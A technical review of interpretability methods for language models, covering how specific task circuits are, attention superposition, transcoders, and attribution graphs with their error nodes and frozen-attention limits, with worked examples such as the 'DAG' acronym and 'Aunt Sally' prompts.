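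To check a circuit for addition, a researcher removes it and measures how far accuracy on addition falls. The researcher then removes circuits found for other tasks, and a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and measures accuracy on addition each time. These are three invented outcomes:

| What the researcher removes | Specific circuit | Circuit that every task needs | General damage |
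|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The addition circuit | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Another task's circuit, on average | 85% | 22% | 25% |
| A matched random set | 88% | 85% | 23% |

The random set exposes general damage, but it can't tell the first two outcomes apart. That takes the other tasks' circuits. Li and Subramani summarise the comparison as a specificity gap:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

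Here Δ with subscript *A* and superscript *B* is the fall in accuracy on task *A* after removing task *B*'s circuit, and |*T*| is the number of tasks. The gap is 65 points for the first outcome and 2 for the second.

They measured this gap for five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the apple-sentence task, multiple-choice questions about colours named in the prompt, easy school science questions, and hard school science questions. They again defined a task's circuit as the nodes that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples, and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

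They also measured consistency, the share of each example's top 10% of components that are also in the task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the top 10% is 70 components, so if 60 of them are in the task's circuit, the share for that example is 86%.

They ran the whole analysis twice, once with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and once with single MLP neurons. These models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. In the table below, reuse is a median and the other rows are averages. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost when the located parts are ablated instead of a matched random set, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy.

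| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits recur from example to example, but ablating them harms other tasks about as much as their own. Ablating neuron circuits mostly harms their own task, but these circuits cover very little of what the model uses on any single example. The RelP average for components also combines different results across models. The gap between own-task and other-task harm was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and within about a point of zero in the other three.

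Two tasks don't fit the neuron result. Removing the neuron circuit for the apple-sentence task didn't change accuracy on that task. On true-or-false logic, some models did barely better than guessing even before the removal, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

### How much of the model the circuits contain

The near-zero gap for components is partly due to what the circuits contain. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 3B and 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Too few MLP blocks remain outside these circuits to form a matching random set. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 also share at least 22, so circuits of this kind can differ little in which MLP blocks they include. Once a model has lost most of its MLP blocks, losing a slightly different selection can hardly make it perform worse.

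RelP's circuits overlap less across tasks, but removing them did only a little more harm than removing random sets. With such a small effect, any difference between the harm to a circuit's own task and the harm to other tasks would also be small.

Specificity also depends on circuit size. When Li and Subramani selected only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. When they selected the top 30% of neurons, the average gap under EAP-IG fell to 18.1 points. So the difference between component and neuron circuits is partly due to how much of the model is removed. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit has 2,242 neurons, about 1% of the total.

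A second experiment is less exposed to these problems. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani took only the components that ranked in the top 10% on every one of the 1,000 examples, then separately removed the shared components and those exclusive to one task. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing components exclusive to one task generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. For addition, however, removing the exclusive components cut accuracy by 95% on addition but by only 25% on other tasks. At least one of the six tasks, addition, therefore has heads or MLP blocks that are largely specific to it.

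In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to all six task circuits under EAP-IG. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which is half of the model's MLP blocks, and three are attention heads, out of 672. One of the heads sends 76% of its attention from the final position to the marker that begins every text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attends to the relevant parts of the prompt, such as the digits in an addition problem, the names in an apple sentence, or the truth values in a logic problem. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt. These heads look general-purpose. Li and Subramani did not analyse the fourteen MLP blocks, which make up most of the overlap.

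### The same tests on dictionary features

Features trained to have a single meaning might be both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce an activation from itself. They used one autoencoder for the residual stream after each layer, with 425,984 features in total.

| Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | Features |
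|---|---|---|---|
| Average reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of intact accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average circuit size | About 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

The features behaved much like neurons, although their circuits were a tenth of the size. Most of the improvement in reuse came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. A dictionary four times as large gave about the same reuse on the three retested tasks.

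The apple-sentence task shows why low reuse does not necessarily mean a bad search. Removing the 256 features that recurred across its examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that select "Mary" differ from those that select another name. If so, a rule that keeps only recurring nodes will discard the ones that select the name.

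This evidence comes from one model and doesn't settle the matter for transcoders. These autoencoders describe what the residual stream contains after a layer, whereas a transcoder describes how an MLP block computes its output. When removing features, the researchers also kept the part of each activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so anything the model computed there remained. That part accounted for as much as 53% of the variance on these prompts.

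### Heads with several jobs, and jobs with several heads

One explanation for the low specificity is that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse. Earlier work on one narrow task had shown that an attention head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 measures the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads from that work on ordinary text and found that this one also joins the pieces of long words, and the pieces of years that the tokenizer splits, such as "1" and "776". Its activations for the three jobs form separate clusters. Removing the head to disrupt the measurement of line width would probably disrupt the processing of dates as well.

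A second head seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were of that kind. Luger and colleagues now think it finds whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copies it, though they aren't fully convinced that this is a single function. Testing only multiple-choice prompts would have given no reason to doubt the narrower description.

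Components can also stay the same while the information passing between them changes, which a list of heads would not show. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier components cause a head to attend where it does, and the directions in the residual stream along which they write. On the apple-sentence task in four languages, the circuits reused the same components, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language. In GPT-2, the signals also depended on which name came first.

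Conversely, several heads can share one job, which is called attention superposition. He and colleagues trained small units to replace attention layers. In Pythia 160M, for example, two heads in the same layer contribute almost equally to a unit that predicts a repeat of "you".

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained 100,000 features to imitate attention layers in an 18-layer model. Each feature moved information between tokens using its own weighted mix of a layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the imitation needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret. If a single head did each job, the restriction should have had little effect.

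Jermyn and colleagues found a similar effect across layers. One dictionary trained jointly on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. They ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting.

Attention superposition makes head scores harder to interpret even when they are exact. If four heads contribute equally to a computation that accounts for 0.6 of the logit difference, each scores about 0.15 and may fall below the cut-off, while a head that contributes slightly to many tasks stays above it. Removing any one of the four also disrupts that head's other functions.

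### Errors in the search

Scoring errors are a second explanation for the overlap between circuits, and Li and Subramani suggest them as one reason why components found in only one task's circuit were rarely specific to that task. A bias that favours MLP blocks on every task could cause the overlap, and EAP-IG and RelP score MLP blocks differently enough to make such a bias plausible. Random errors couldn't cause it, because they would make the circuits for different tasks differ more.

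Random errors do matter when inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this inference on a copying task in five Pythia models, using prompts grouped by how common their tokens are. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure and seemed to specialise by token frequency, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same kind of prompt also gave different circuits.

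To check that the method could detect a real difference, the same study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure. Low overlap between two lists of neurons is therefore weak evidence that a model performs two tasks differently. Li and Subramani's specificity gap is better evidence because it is measured by removing the neurons and testing what the model can still do.

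### Tasks that share machinery

The overlap may also be real, since related tasks could reasonably use the same parts of a model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the apple-sentence task with questions such as "What color is the pencil?", asked after a list of coloured objects. In GPT-2 Medium, 25 of the 32 heads that were important for either task were important for both.

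In both tasks the model detects a repeated word, and name movers (colour movers in the colour task) copy an answer from earlier in the prompt. The repeated word identifies the name to avoid in the apple sentence, but the object to look for in the colour task. The colour task therefore uses three heads that gather information about the question in place of the S-inhibition heads.

The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to steer the mover heads away from the wrong colours, as in the apple-sentence circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as expected from that circuit, which is stronger evidence for a shared procedure than the overlap alone.

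Li and Subramani object that earlier studies of this kind don't rule out components that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues partly answer this for heads by pointing out that the circuit for completing a war's end date in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the apple-sentence circuit in that model. But they compared only heads, while most of the components shared by all six tasks in Llama were MLP blocks. Both sets of findings could be true if related tasks share heads and nearly all tasks share MLP blocks.

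Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, examine in more detail what related tasks share. They studied a common error in which a model repeats an irrelevant answer from earlier in its prompt. For instance, the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes the model more likely to say "Tokyo". For each of 19 relations, such as capitals, colours and kinds of animal, they searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the right answer. They then repeated the search on a mixture of relations.

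| Heads removed (80 in each set) | Share of the lost preference for the right answer restored |
|---|---|
| Found on a mixture of relations | 146% |
| Found on the same relation | 140% |
| Rarely found on any relation | 8% |

Values above 100% mean the model ended up favoring the right answer more strongly than it did without the distraction. Random sets of heads had almost no effect or made things worse.

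On average, a single-relation search shared 33 of its 80 heads with the mixed search, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation search, but this is weaker evidence of overlap because 19 random sets of 80 heads would include about 63 of them. A set still worked best on the relation it came from, and slightly better on similar relations than on dissimilar ones.

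*Weight Patching* (2026) found less sharing among six instruction-following tasks, such as writing without commas or adding a title. The highest-ranked heads and neurons overlapped little between tasks. Copying the weights of 2,000 neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its base version usually helped most on the task used to find those neurons. But because this method compares two versions of one model, components that work the same way in both will not stand out, even if many tasks depend on them.

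### What a broad location is good for

A consistent component circuit is still evidence that the model depends on those components. If removing certain MLP blocks destroys addition and removing a properly matched random set does not, the model needs those blocks to add. It takes more evidence to call them the model's addition circuit or to predict that disabling them would remove only addition. Li and Subramani's results give little support for either claim, except for addition itself, where the exclusive components and the smallest circuits were largely specific to the task.

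An attention head with several functions can still have a well-defined role in one comparison. Replacing a name mover head's output with its value on the matched prompt changes much less than ablating the head does, so the result concerns the choice between "Mary" and "John", whatever else the head does. Li and Subramani mention this kind of replacement as an alternative to mean ablation, and it would test specificity more fairly for components with several functions.

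Rewriting an MLP matrix to change one fact may disturb other behaviours that depend on the same matrix. Experiments that remove whole components show that such side effects are likely enough to test for, but they don't estimate the size of those effects, because removing a component is a far larger change than a typical edit. The results apply less directly to methods that change a single direction in the model's activations.

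Searching on varied examples of a behaviour can make an intervention more precise than searching on a narrower task. Zheng and Shi tested their head sets on ordinary factual prompts with no distracting sentence. Removing the set found by searching across mixed relations left performance close to the original, while removing the sets found on single relations reduced it more on average. They suggest that a search on capitals alone also picks up heads that help the model recall capitals, whereas a search across many relations favours heads that contribute to the copying error in all of them. This is a reason to use varied examples when trying to suppress one behaviour, and to measure the side effects on tasks left out of the search.

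## What a transcoder circuit shows and what it leaves out

Patching an MLP block at one token gives a single number for everything the block does there. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports EAP-IG circuits in Gemma 2 2B that contain the layer 14 MLP block both for facts that change over time and for facts that don't, but the scores don't show why the block matters. A transcoder breaks the block's work into features, and an attribution graph links these features into steps.

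### Training a transcoder

A transcoder resembles an MLP block, but it is much wider and only a few of its features are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \operatorname{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where *x* is the vector that the MLP block reads and *z* lists the features' activations. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

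To train a transcoder, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record what the block reads and outputs at each token. They then adjust the transcoder, but not the model, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \operatorname{MLP}(x) - \operatorname{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in reproducing the block's output. The second term penalises the features' total activation, which keeps most features at zero on any one token.

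A sparse autoencoder can have the same architecture and penalty as a transcoder, but it reproduces the vector it reads. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) criticises autoencoders for compressing activations instead of modelling what a component does.

Transcoders make it easier than autoencoders do to trace a computation through an MLP block. If one autoencoder describes the vector before the block and another describes the vector after it, an earlier feature affects a later one through thousands of neurons, and the size of the effect changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. Patching that prompt does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature. The direct connection between two transcoder features at the same token is the same for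 every input. It is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

Transcoders seem to lose little interpretability or accuracy compared with autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to interpret 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia 410M, without knowing which were which. They succeeded with 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained matched pairs of transcoders and autoencoders on an image-generating model. In all six comparisons, the transcoders reproduced the MLP output as well as the autoencoders or slightly better, with the same number of active features.

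Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here *a* lists the activations of the features that read at layer *ℓ*′, and the training error is summed over all layers. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the motive is that separate transcoders for each layer tend to learn the same feature repeatedly, and these copies clutter the graph.

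### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes one prompt. Building it takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and replace each MLP output with the sum of what the active features write.
2. Add an error node at each layer and token position, equal to the real MLP output minus this sum.
3. Freeze every attention pattern, and the scale that each normalisation divides by, at its value from the real run.
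4. Compute the linear effect of each token embedding, feature and error node on each later feature and on the output logits.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output.

After the third step, the features' own activation functions are the only nonlinear operations left. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the direct effects are then exact but exclude any effect a feature has on where a head attends.

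The effect of one feature on another, called an edge, is the source's activation times a fixed weight. The weight measures how well the source's output, once frozen heads and residual connections have carried it to the target's position, matches the target's encoder vector:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\,\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t$$

Here *a<sub>s</sub>* is the source's activation, *d<sub>s</sub>* is its decoder vector for layer *ℓ*, *e<sub>t</sub>* is the target's encoder vector, and *J* is the matrix that describes how the source's output is carried to the target. For an ordinary transcoder, the sum has only one term.

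In this invented example, features A and B are active on two earlier words. One attention head carries their outputs to the final position, where feature C reads them. The match is the dot product of the source's output, after the head's value and output matrices, with C's encoder vector:

| Source | Activation | Match with C | Attention weight | Edge to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
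| Feature B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Error node | | | | 0.8 |
| **Total** | | | | **4.0** |

Ignoring bias terms, C's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function that outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged, so with a threshold of 1, C's activation is 4.0. If C's weight on the "right" logit is 0.7, C adds 2.8 to that logit. Halving A's activation would lower C's activation to 3.0 and its contribution to the logit to 2.1.

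To prune, the method takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. C then gets 50% of its input from A, 30% from B and 20% from the error node. A path's strength is the product of these shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains.

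### The steps behind "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the invented acronym with "DAG". Because "DAG" is a single token, the model had to put all three letters together before producing any of them.

The graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter:

| Step | Where | Examples of feature groups |
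|---|---|---|
| Recognise the word | At the word itself | "Digital", "Analytics", "Group" |
| Promote its first letter in the right place | At the final token | "say D_", "say _A" |
| Combine the letters | At the final token | "say DA_", "say DAG" |

The researchers wrote these labels after looking at the texts that most activate each feature and the tokens it promotes. They also grouped the features by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but only the word's first letter, D, matters on this prompt. Other features represent that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already contains the N.

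Component scores would not separate these steps. The features for "say \_A", "say DA\_" and "say DAG" are all in layer 13 or later, at the same token, where patching gives one score per MLP block. A well-chosen counterfactual prompt, such as one with "Global" in place of "Digital", could show which blocks depend on the first letter, but not that one part of a block promotes the A while another part joins it to the D.

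The researchers tested the graph in the real model by setting each group's activations to the negative of their normal values. Inhibiting the features for a word lowered the features for its initial, and inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered "say DA\_". Inhibiting the "say \_A" group, a single feature, had only a minor effect on the answer until they set it to negative five times its normal value.

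In a second case, from a joint report by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe Gemma 2 2B completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas become active first, followed by features that promote "Austin", which is evidence that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model doesn't rely on that step alone.

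### How much of the model the features reproduce

One way to test a dictionary is to run the model with every MLP block replaced by the features, no error nodes, and attention working normally. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, this replacement model's most probable token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used a random sample of ordinary text, restricted to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure doesn't apply to text in general, because the sample excludes easy tokens, on which agreement would probably be higher, and every token the original got wrong.

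An agreement of 50% is low considering how well the features reproduce the individual MLP outputs:

| Largest dictionary | 18-layer model | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised error in MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

An error in one layer changes the next layer's input, and these errors can compound until the model's answer changes. Attribution graphs avoid this by adding error nodes, but this leaves part of each computation unexplained.

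The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the token embeddings along paths free of error nodes. For example, if nodes A and B supply 50% and 30% of the output's input, error node C supplies the other 20%, and A and B get all their input from embeddings, the score is 80%. If half of A's input came from another error node, the score would fall to 25% + 30% = 55%. The less strict completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and embeddings, even if an error node lies further back.

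On one prompt, about telephone interviews with patent examiners, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. Newer designs have brought small gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) divides a fixed budget of 360 active features among the layters differently for each token. This raised the replacement score by 0.04 compared with giving each layer an equal share.

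Pruning generally cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. For the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

All these scores describe the graph, so they don't measure faithfulness in the sense used for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, which requires running the model with only the circuit intact. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that responds to maths problems.

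Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When Claude Haiku 3.5 refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal at the end of the prompt but could not trace what had activated those features. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block the important paths in many other cases.

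### Why an exact match proves little

With the error nodes added, the features reproduce the original model's output on the prompt exactly. This would be true of any transcoder. Even one that always outputs zero would match, because each error node would then equal the entire MLP output.

Even a dictionary with no errors on its training data can work differently from the model. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates this with a network that computes absolute values, which takes two neurons for each number:

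$$|x| = \operatorname{ReLU}(x) + \operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose the training data often repeat the same list of ten numbers. A transcoder could imitate the network on that list with ten active features, one for each number. A single feature that recognises the whole list and outputs all ten answers would match the network just as well, and the sparsity penalty would favour it. The difference shows only when one of the numbers changes. The network then adjusts one answer, but the single feature weakens or switches off, which affects all ten.

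Researchers therefore compare how the model and the graph respond to changes. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how the activations of later features changed in the model. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores.

They also applied the same perturbations to the real model and the error-corrected replacement, with attention patterns frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reproduced the MLP outputs better.

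Some results of these experiments are almost certain to match the graph. If a researcher inhibits the "Digital" features while holding attention fixed, the "say D\_" features fall because of the same weights that were used to calculate the edge in the graph. Only the later effects, on "say DA\_" and the answer, test whether the graph is right. The researchers also chose the range of layers in which each intervention had the largest effect on the answer, and often had to push features far below zero. The results support the main steps of a graph, but not the sizes of its individual edges.

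### What frozen attention hides

Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features at the first "Sally" have strong edges to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name from there. The model attended to that "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt", but a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show this.

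The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B among the options but doesn't show how the model selected B as the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues report that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts. The weak influence of "National" in the "DAG" graph may have the same cause, since they suspect the word mainly affects where heads attend.

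For the apple sentence, which is a task of this kind, a transcoder graph would probably connect features at "Mary" to the answer. It would omit the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries, which the patching tests described earlier can measure.

An edge in a transcoder circuit sums every route between two features, so it is hard to tell which attention heads moved the information. In GPT-2 small, a signal crossing three layers can, at each layer, either pass through one of twelve heads or stay in the residual stream. This gives 13³ = 2,197 combinations, not counting the different token positions it could pass through.

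### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The score is a product of the vectors at the query and key positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the product expands into

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

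where *a* and *u* are the activations and directions of the features at the query position, *b* and *v* are those at the key position, and *W<sub>QK</sub>* combines the head's query and key matrices. A large term means that this pair of features draws the head's attention to that position.

To learn which heads carry an edge, they gave up transcoders for these graphs and trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. Every edge then spans one layer, so it can pass through several heads side by side but not through a chain of them. The contribution of head *h* is

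$$a_s\, a_t \big(v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big) A^h_{t,s}$$

in which *A* is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The price is that effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt in question. Kamath and colleagues also tried dictionaries that replace or describe the attention layers, but found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

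For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copy the name responded to two properties of the token at the key position: it was a name, and it was the name of an aunt or uncle. To check this, the researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle signal in the keys of the 3–10% of heads that contributed most. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered other typical names for aunts. The researchers needed fewer than half as many heads to get this effect when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

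The researchers' most informative case is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. When they changed "yellow" to "red", features at "banana" still fed the features that led to the answer, without any clear difference in which banana features were involved. The difference was in the heads, with one group attending from the colour to the fruit when the two fit and another when they clash. A graph that sums over heads would hide this difference. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of both groups changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

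The method explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern. "Sally" can have a high score and still receive little attention if another position scores higher, and researchers must look for such competition by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. In the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attended to "1945" because of "correct answer" features there, but error nodes obscured how information from the question reached those features.

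OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, instead replaces attention layers as well as MLP blocks, so the small attention units of He and colleagues become nodes in the graph alongside the transcoder features. Their first trial, on a two-layer model, recovered the circuit for continuing a repeated sequence, but the model was too limited to show much else. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers such graphs for Qwen3 1.7B and lists the query and key features that contribute most to where each attention unit attends. These graphs could include the step that a "Sally" graph lacks, but replacing attention layers adds a second source of reconstruction error.

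### At which layer?

A cross-layer feature's layer is the one where it reads from the residual stream, but its effects may occur many layers later. An MLP block reads and writes at the same layer. The two methods can therefore place the same computation at different layers without contradicting each other.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduces them all to features in layer 1. The average path in such a graph was 3.7 steps long with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the repetition occurs because the residual stream grows with depth in many models, so a signal has to be amplified repeatedly to stay noticeable. A cross-layer feature can represent all of that amplification at once.

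Cross-layer graphs are easier to read, but they can leave out real steps. In the ordinary graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other, but the cross-layer graph shows none of this exchange.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose true computation is known. The dictionary could turn a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs. An invented case shows why training can favour this. Suppose that layer 1 of a network computes "A and B", and layer 2 combines the result with C. When all three are true, two dictionaries can reproduce both layers:

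| Dictionary | Active in layer 1 | Active in layer 2 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the network | "A and B" | "Both, and C" | 2 |
| Takes a shortcut | "A, B and C", writing to both layers | None | 1 |

The second dictionary needs another feature for inputs where A and B are true but C is false. But the two features are never active together, so the sparsity penalty still favours the shortcut. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

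A claim about which layer's MLP performs a computation is therefore safer if it comes from patching the MLP blocks themselves, or from transcoders whose features write only to their own layer.

### When the features don't explain the answer

An attribution graph contains only features that are active on its prompt, so it misses cases where the absence of a feature matters. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 has "can't answer" features that become inactive when the prompt contains a familiar name. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", much as one chooses a counterfactual prompt for patching.

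A graph for one prompt may also be of little use for understanding the next. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues describe a related problem with addition. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show a collection of lookup features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Each graph may accurately describe how the model computes one sum without showing the general method.

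David Udell's team got a negative result with circuits built from sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small. They used gradients to link the features, then examined the most important feature just before the output for each of five prompts. Only two of the five features predicted the model's next token. For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", the top feature promoted fragments of code. Even in the two successful cases, earlier features were unclear or seemed unrelated, such as one for casual exclamations.

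Five prompts is a small sample, and it is strict to judge each one by a single feature. The top feature for "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" promoted surnames that follow Michael, which is at least a partial explanation. Udell concludes that circuits need features that span layers, but the project did not test any, and such features can introduce the shortcuts just described.

A larger study, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), raises doubts about transcoders. It examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single MLP neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors nearly the same as the neuron's. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. The remaining features matched the MLP block poorly on a test of mechanism,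 which compares how the outputs of the block and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input.

They also trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that reappeared when training started from a different random seed:

| Features in the dictionary | Reappear with another seed | Of these, copies of a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
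| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Only about 2% of the features in the largest dictionary reappeared, and by Shabalin and Piotrowski's own count, about half of those were not copies of neurons. Their conclusion that such copies may be the only stable structure transcoders find in an MLP block therefore seems too strong.

The other features can still correspond to real concepts. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The feature responded to the phrase in 76% of cases, while the neuron did so in almost none.

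## Choosing heads and blocks, neurons or a dictionary

A transcoder is not the only way to look inside an MLP block. Each block already contains thousands of neurons, and a researcher can score every one of them without training anything. The choice between whole components, neurons and dictionary features depends mostly on the question:

| Question | Scores for heads and MLP blocks | Scores for neurons | Transcoder graph |
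|---|---|---|---|
| Does attention or an MLP block do the work? | Yes, with exact patching of whole sublayers | Covers only the MLP side | Poorly, because an edge merges all the heads it passes through |
| Which layer? | Yes | Yes, because a neuron reads and writes in one layer | Yes with ordinary transcoders, less clearly with cross-layer ones |
| Which token position? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one prompt |
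| Why did a head attend there? | Partly: path patching finds the earlier heads responsible | Not if the method freezes attention | Not unless the graph includes query and key features |
| Which concept do the activations represent? | Only by comparing well-chosen prompts | Often | Often |
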